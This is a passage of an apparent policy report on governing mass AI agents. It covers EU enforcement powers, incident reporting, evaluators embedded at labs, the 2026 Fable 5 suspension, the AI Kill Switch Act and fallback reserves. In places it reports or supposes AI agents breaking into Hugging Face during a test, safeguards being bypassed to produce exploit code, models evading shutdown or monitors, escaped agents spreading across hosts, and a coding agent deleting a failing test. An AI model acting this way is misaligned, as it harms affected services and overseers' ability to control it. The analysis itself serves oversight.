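Testing could still help with correlated behavior. Suppose an institute gives a new model the stranded passenger's task 1,000 times, and in 900 runs the agent picks the same early train. Each run succeeds by ordinary standards because the passenger gets home, but together the runs show that agents on this model will crowd onto one option.

The institute could publish that figure before the model goes on sale, but it could not know how many agents will face the choice on a given night. If the train has 400 free seats and 300 agents are looking, about 270 will try to book it and all of them will get seats. If 3,000 are looking, about 2,700 will try, and about 2,300 of them will fail and move to their second choice at the same time. The model is identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires live information.

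### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission's AI Office has a much firmer legal basis. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers, economists and policy specialists.

These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers' duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

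A case would normally move through several stages:

1. The AI Office raises its concerns with the provider in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. These are informal, and the Office prefers to start with them.
2. If they don't settle the matter, the Commission can demand documents and information. It can also demand access to the model so that its staff or outside experts can evaluate it.
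3. The Commission can then tell the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes.
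4. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough to earn a fine.

Under the Act, the Commission may "request" a withdrawal. In practice, the request is close to an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

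There seems to be no public case so far of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which is unsurprising after four months. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office expected its informal dialogues to continue, and perhaps intensify, after August.

These powers suit a model with a dangerous flaw that its provider won't fix. They would work poorly against a rush on a booking site. The Commission would need to build a case against one provider, but the rush might involve models from four, and it would be over before the case was ready. Withdrawing a model would also cut off every hospital and bank that uses it, and would not remove existing copies if its weights are open.

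### Fifteen days and six seconds

Public bodies mostly hear about incidents because the law requires developers to report them. California's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text on CounselStack.

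In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American providers signed in 2025 and Meta did not, turns that phrase into deadlines for a first report:

| Rule | What has happened | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
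| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A North American balancing authority collects new data on its area at least every six seconds, which adds up to at least 14,400 sets of readings in 24 hours and 216,000 in 15 days.

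This comparison is a little unfair to the AI laws, because grid companies also file incident reports, which NERC gives them about a day to submit. Those reports are meant to help people learn from failures, not to keep the power on. AI regulators, however, have only the reports, without the live measurements that grid operators also use.

California's reporting period also starts when the developer discovers the incident, which can be long after it happened. OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI worked out what had happened on about 20 July. If the breach counted as a critical safety incident, the report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the first break-in. For Anthropic's January incident, the reporting period would have started about seven months after it happened.

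The breach may not have counted under California's definition, which covers events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Ten thousand well-behaved agents that overload a railway's reservation system would fall outside it.

California's Office of Emergency Services is used to responding quickly, since it runs a 24-hour warning center for fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The state's AI incident reporting rules let it review reports and pass them to other parts of government, but give it no power to stop a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized summary each year.

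### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have had a closer view than most regulators have. After a series of incidents that summer, several AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR was getting access similar to an employee's.

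Anthropic has given six METR staff equipment, office space and the use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some information, such as customers' data or details of how it builds its models. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

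Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The team has similar access but not the same authority, because a bank examiner reports to a public body that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish its findings.

METR's first report from this kind of access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment. For this work, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, which went beyond the categories in its October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions freely,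 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. It is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
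- METR will look for misbehavior in records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the company's tests for problems such as deception.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms of access. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts of past runs. OpenAI decides whether to give them more access. They are not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce says this arrangement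 is not comparable to employee-like access.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and other researchers warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

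Even if these teams had perfect access, their work would differ from a control room's. They study a company's own models and safeguards over weeks or months, mostly from records. Nobody has asked them to monitor customers' agents around the clock, and they have no authority to stop an agent.

Two exercises on METR's list of publications come closest. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, two researchers did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Monitoring systems need this kind of testing as well as people who respond to their alerts.

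### Could an institute grow into the job?

Safety institutes lack the conflicts of interest that providers and platforms have, because they don't sell models or run shops that compete with other people's agents. Rival companies already show them unreleased models, and evaluators can compare companies with one another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared models and information so that METR could judge whether their internal agents might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

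Money need not be an obstacle either. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, nearly five times the American center's annual operating budget. A government that wanted a larger institute could presumably fund one at that level.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. I think this is a serious problem for audits of that risk, but a smaller one for a balancing authority, which would often need only to count requests and compare them with what a service can handle.

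In practice, operating needs a different kind of organization from research. A research team can choose its question, spend eleven weeks on it and report that the answer is uncertain, but an operator has to decide within minutes, on poor information, whether to interrupt other people's work. Operators also have to be on duty at all hours, including public holidays. A week has 168 hours, and after leave and training one person covers perhaps 30 of them, so each desk needs five or six people. Ten desks would take more than half of the British institute's technical staff. METR's team on the Anthropic report was too small to staff one desk around the clock.

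Attackers would also try much harder to break into an organization if it could halt thousands of companies' agents. METR, which has no such power, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A safety institute that set the limits for agents, ordered the cuts and then investigated failures would be judging its own decisions. On the North American grid, separate bodies write the standards, approve them and run the system, so someone other than the operator can find fault with how it is run. The institute might also lose some of the access it now has, because a company may be less willing to show an unreleased model to people who can switch off its products.

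NERC's history suggests how an institute might develop. Utilities founded it as a voluntary body in 1968, after a blackout across the northeastern United States, and for decades it could only urge them to follow its rules. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. NERC gained a great deal of authority, but the control rooms stayed with companies that already had the meters and telephone lines to power stations.

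An AI institute could measure how similarly a model's agents behave, specify the live data that providers and platforms must share, and run drills to test whether a rate limit slows 3,000 agents at once. Someone else would still have to give the order during an emergency, and that order would need the force of law unless every company involved had agreed in advance to obey it.

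## Can a government order agents to stop, and what happened when one did?

In June 2026 a US government order took two AI models out of use worldwide within hours, so a government can make a model provider stop its agents. But officials had meant the order to affect only foreigners, and they took 18 days to lift it. Legislators have since proposed more carefully designed shutdown powers. Most of these target a dangerous model or one that escapes its owner's control, and would probably not apply to thousands of obedient agents that cause harm only in combination.

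### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model anywhere, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

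Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, but agents that relied on Fable 5 stopped unless their programs switched to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might have built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents, some of which adopted the latest model automatically. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. There seems to be no public count of the agents that stopped or of the work they left unfinished.

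Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Fable 5 returned the next day.

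### Was it an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. They take effect without public notice or consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

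Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions cited in the letter. One concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied the order to people from every country and did not identify any such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only its answers, not its parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's essay therefore calls it a considerable stretch to describe this as a release. Commerce might reply that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train its own model.

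Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. But he doubted that remote use of a model was an export, and noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote use under the law. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor basis for a balancing authority. It gave Commerce power only over foreigners' access. An American passenger's agent stopped too, but only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. The rules also exempt widely disseminated software, and an open-weight model would have a strong claim to that exemption.

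### A disputed danger

The order followed a report describing how Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model find flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. He also said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

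Anthropic considered the flaws minor. It later gave the same exploitation task to several other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could do it. If that is right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publish an assessment that outsiders could compare with the company's. The government did not publish the letter either, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

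In March, the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the June order as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) suggests that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners but did not send it a similar order. The government had not published its criteria, so nobody outside it could tell whether it treated the companies differently because of their models or because of its dispute with Anthropic.

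Anthropic has since begun drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring ways around a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much the method adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A shared score would help officials explain an order like the one in June, but not an order about a rush of agents on a booking site.

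### Writing an order that a company can carry out

The June case answers one of the questions from the power grid comparison, whether anyone would obey an order to stop. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. However, Commerce had defined its target by nationality, which Anthropic's systems could not detect, so the company had to stop everyone.

Grid operators avoid this problem by giving instructions in megawatts, which a power station can measure. An order about agents could likewise limit a provider to sending a booking site 10,000 requests a minute. Such an order would be easier to follow than the one in June, because the provider would not need to know who the passengers were, and gentler, because no hospital would lose its agents.

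The letter also left Anthropic and the government to negotiate how the suspension would end. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The law did not require approval to release a model, so in practice the letter had created a licensing system for one company.

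Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair, transparent process set out in law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly complained about the lack of a trusted process and proportionate remedies. Kessler expected more rules on releasing advanced models but told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

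### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would create such a process. The bill followed both the Fable order and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency.

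The bill covers a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, or runs a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

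If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or 10,000 chips running for about five and a half months. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before the law applied. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this then. A company that published an open-weight model without hosting it would probably fall outside the bill, although the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their models.

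Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. They would also need a way to suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that posed a risk of a serious incident or broke the law or the company's terms of service.

Gentler measures are less certain. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated system, with steps such as slowing a model, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the ability to slow a model as a requirement, but the bill leaves that decision to the Secretary. Without such a requirement, a company might build only an off switch, and an official could not then order it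 to make a 30% reduction.

### Orders, fines and appeals

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model and its records, warn affected users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance and report to Congress.

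A company that violated an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. The $20 million maximum is about 13 times the maximum for a single violation on the American grid. For a company that barely met the revenue condition, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order while it waited. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If the same deadlines had applied to the Fable order, Anthropic could have petitioned by 14 June and had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. But the Secretary might have refused, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

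The bill might not have allowed that order in the first place. It defines a covered incident as any of the following, outside structured testing:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
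- It gets out of control, which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters without permission.

Amazon's researchers had looked for a weakness in Fable 5, and nobody had shown that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The sponsors presumably think an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer in a structured test, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

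The AI Kill Switch Act has not become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Ten thousand agents that did as they were told

Suppose Congress had passed the bill before the airport closed. The agents of the 10,000 stranded passengers run on four companies' models, 2,500 on each. The agents overload the railway's reservation system, which fails nationwide for a day and causes $120 million of damage.

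On the most natural reading, no covered incident has occurred. None of the agents has resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Each one tried to book a seat, as its passenger wanted, and the reservation system failed because of the total number of requests. A lawyer for the government could still argue that the agents' conduct was unintended because no developer intended the system to fail.

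The damage threshold creates a second difficulty because the bill refers to the conduct of a particular system. If each model accounts for a quarter of the damage, its share is $30 million, well below the $100 million required. If all the passengers had used the same model, it would have passed the threshold. Whether the law covers a failure could therefore depend on how the market was divided.

If the Secretary overcame both problems, the order would go to "the covered entity at issue". Here that could be four model providers, and perhaps a travel-app company if it earned enough from AI. The Secretary would need grounds for an order against each of them, because stopping the agents on only one model would leave 7,500 other agents competing for the seats. The railway could most easily limit requests to its own system, but it would not receive an order, because it does not sell AI.

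The bill's requirement that providers be able to suspend a "use pattern" could still be useful. To comply, a provider would probably need to find and stop one kind of activity across many accounts, which is close to what a balancing authority would want. But the bill would need a trigger based on the load agents place on a service, whatever their owners intended.

### What the other proposals would do

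Several other proposals would give governments power over AI systems, though none had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Main power over a dangerous system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendations published in November |
| British amendment | Emergency power over data centers | The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September |
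| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator could block dangerous models | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator would have to approve advanced models before release | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator could block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |

California's plan has changed the most. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The state's later law on frontier models began as a bill without that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Newsom revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting recommendations, outsiders would verify companies' shutdown plans (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading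 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

Several of the largest model providers are headquartered in California, so a state order could have effects far beyond the state. If a company could not separate Californian users from the rest, it might again have to switch off a model for everyone.

An order under the British proposal would not reach a British passenger's agent if it called a model in an American data center. Hale (2026) quotes a version of this objection in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. An order to shut a British data center would also stop other customers' work there, much of it unrelated to agents.

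The three federal proposals are broader than the AI Kill Switch Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let stronger state laws stand. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Like the European Commission's powers, these measures are better suited to decisions about dangerous models than to a brief surge of ordinary agents.

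### Finding the right switch

An order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from chips and data centers to networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who control the mechanism and may have had no part in building the model.

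Each level also offers narrow and broad options. A data center can disconnect one chip or the entire building, and a network company can block one internet address or cut the links between many. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software company MuleSoft sells deployers a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The switch blocks the credentials an agent needs, so it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

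Before giving an order, officials would need to work out where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure, and how to confirm it had worked. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the answers depend on the incident. The provider can restrict access if an attacker is using a commercial model, but several companies may need to act together if an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing.

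Suppose an agent that runs on an open-weight model is attacking hospitals from a rented server. An order to stop it would have to go to the compute host rather than the model's developer, and officials would need to know which host to call. If the agent had copied itself to servers at 50 hosts and each call took ten minutes, one official would need more than eight hours to reach them all, and the agent might have moved again by then.

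The best measure for the stranded passengers is the railway's own limit on requests. If the railway failed to set one, an official could turn to the booking sites or the model providers.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that American officials could not lawfully cut the electricity fast enough to stop an escaped system. They would first have to find the building, and then deal with its backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection. If private firms refused to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

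### Who should hold the switch?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act would empower the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the Commerce Secretary was the one who acted in June, and California wants an authority of its own. If California ordered a model to stop while federal officials were relying on it to defend their networks, the company would face conflicting demands, and the bill has no rule for resolving them.

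The objection about what to shut off applies more strongly to the June order than to the bill. Lieu and Moran want a response that starts with slowing a system and moves to a full shutdown only if necessary. Their bill would also make the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Still, a company may lack options short of a full shutdown unless the Secretary's rules require them.

The bill's grounds for intervention include deaths and damages, which can be counted, and "pursuing an unintended goal," which is much broader. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued an unintended goal, but few people would want a cabinet secretary to intervene. Requiring a proportionate response would limit what the Secretary could order, but people could still dispute whether the power applied at all.

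The sponsors' best argument comes from Lieu's office, which replies that the government needs clear authority because Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5. Officials have already shown that they will stop a model without a dedicated law, so rejecting the bill would leave them with that power and leave companies without the bill's deadlines and reports to Congress. One supporter also compares a kill switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. That may be true for a deployer who controls the switch, but it is less reassuring when an official with a grudge might control it.

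The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government will shut down an American model whenever someone reports one. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and treats the switch itself as a danger. The title is overdramatic, but the switch does create a security problem. Someone who stole the ability to shut down a widely used model could stop agents in thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies at once. A thief who could only limit agents' requests to one booking site would do far less damage, which is another reason to give officials narrow controls as well as an off switch.

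## What would replace the agents that are slowed or stopped?

Whoever stops a group of agents also has to deal with the work they were doing. Suppose an official halts the model behind 6,000 of the stranded passengers' agents. Those passengers stay at the airport unless they book for themselves or their travel app switches to another model. Many apps will switch, and the new model's provider may fail when it gets thousands of extra requests within a minute. Some agents will have stopped after cancelling a passenger's old ticket but before buying a new one.

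Grid operators hold reserves so that an emergency cut does less damage than the problem it solves. Some substitutes could serve as reserves for agents that are slowed or stopped, but few firms have tested theirs, and several of these substitutes could fail at the same time.

### When 1,500 megawatts left at once

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. The line's automatic controls cut the power, then repeatedly switched it back on in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the area's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

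About 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid during those dips, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of the load.

Most of the loss came from a rule that many of the data centers shared. Their equipment counts voltage dips and typically moves the site to backup power after three within a minute, where it stays until a person reconnects it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

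The grid now had too much generation. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising the voltage. NERC did not think the event had endangered the grid, but it pointed out that operators had planned for large losses of generation and not for losses of load on this scale.

PJM reports that after a line fault in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, 2,970 MW of data center load disconnected, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, and its operators needed nine minutes to bring area control error back within the limit. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at AWS, argues that no individual setting was wrong and that the sites disconnected together because the industry had repeated the same designs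 from campus to campus.

Software that calls AI models can have a similar rule. A travel app might switch from model A to model B after three failed requests in a minute, and stay there until an engineer switches it back. That protects a single app, but if a thousand apps have the same setting, a brief run of errors at A could send all their traffic to B for hours.

The comparison is not exact. When requests stop arriving, the people who were relying on the agents are harmed, as is whichever service receives the work next, but the model provider's servers are not.

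### The rush to the next model

Pandey and Singh (2026) ran into this problem by accident in *ContinuityBench*. They work for Metriqual, a company that sells software for switching between model providers, and were testing 100 conversations at once. When the main provider failed, all 100 moved to a fallback that accepted only 15 requests a minute. Each rejected conversation retried after exactly two seconds, which comes to 3,000 requests a minute. The fallback never recovered, and the switching software crashed.

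Pandey and Singh stopped the crashes by roughly doubling the wait after each failure, up to 30 seconds, and adding a random fraction of a second. But even if all 100 conversations waited the full 30 seconds between attempts, they would still send 200 requests a minute to a service that accepts 15. The final tests used a different fallback provider.

A brief fault can start such a rush. In Pandey and Singh's *FailureAtlas* (2026), a companion paper, one momentary server error led 100 agents to retry at the same time, and a quarter of their requests failed permanently.

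A substitute agent must also take over half-finished tasks. In 750 simulated failures, Pandey and Singh forwarded the whole conversation to the substitute model, which then recalled the fact it needed 744 times. It never did so when they forwarded only the latest message, which did not contain the fact. An early version of their test software mixed up the histories of simultaneous conversations, and the success rate fell to about 28%. An agent that received another passenger's history might book a ticket in the wrong name. Even a perfect history may not show whether a payment went through if the agent stopped before the bank replied.

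People also switch services at the same time. Searches for alternatives surged during a ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. Claude later went down during a campaign urging people to leave ChatGPT, and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the influx of users may help explain the failure.

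### What could serve as a reserve

Spare capacity at other providers can replace the agents well when only one provider is in trouble. On 3 September 2026, however, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for 93 minutes, according to Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, an outage at its data center in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologized to "impacted compute partners", so more than one AI company may depend on the same data center. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

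A firm can choose a substitute model in advance. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends ranking models on the ability the task needs, choosing the next-best one from a different provider, and recording how much worse it is. This is sensible for one bank, but if every bank consults the same rankings, they will all pick the same substitute.

Switching to another model is also the wrong remedy for a rush of requests. If someone stops 3,000 agents to spare a booking site and their work moves to a different model, the site receives the same requests again. Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, adding models from more providers did not address the main cause of correlated errors, which was the models' shared underlying assumptions.

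An earlier version of the same model is often the easiest replacement, since the provider knows how to run it and customers have used it. This works when a fault or government ban affects only the new version, as when Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available during the Fable 5 order, but not when the provider's data centers or login system have failed.

Simpler software can take over routine work. An airline's ordinary rebooking program could put every stranded passenger on a flight the next day, which would also remove most of the reason to rush for the train. Such programs are predictable and don't need an AI provider, but they can't help a passenger who has to reach a hospital tonight.

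Trained staff can deal with unusual cases, but they are slow to assemble. *APRA's AI letter*, by the law firm MinterEllison, suggests asking whether a team could return to manual work within 48 hours, using existing staff and written procedures. That may be fast enough for assessing insurance applications, but a hospital whose scheduling agent has stopped needs people much sooner, and they need to have practiced.

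The remaining option is to pay some customers to accept interruption. Electricity companies call this demand response when a factory is paid to cut its consumption at the grid operator's request. Savalia wants data centers to cut their consumption only on those terms. Much agent work, such as sorting old invoices or drafting next month's marketing, could also wait. Model providers already sell cheaper processing for jobs that can wait up to a day, so they would mainly need to add a promise to stop on request. Pausing this work frees capacity immediately, and it can't fail the way a second provider can.

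### The price of covering the largest loss

Suppose three models do all the agent work in some industry. Model A does 60,000 tasks an hour, B does 25,000 and C does 15,000. B and C can each do 20% more for a while, which adds 5,000 + 3,000 = 8,000 tasks an hour. If A stops, the other 52,000 tasks an hour have to wait or go to people. If one person can do ten tasks an hour, doing them all would take 5,200 people.

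NESO's rule is to hold enough reserve to cover the loss of any one generating unit. Applied here, it would require 60 units of reserve outside A, which is 52 more than B and C have. If each unit of capacity costs $1 million a month, used or not, the extra reserve would add $52 million a month to the $100 million cost of the 100 units in normal use, an increase of about half.

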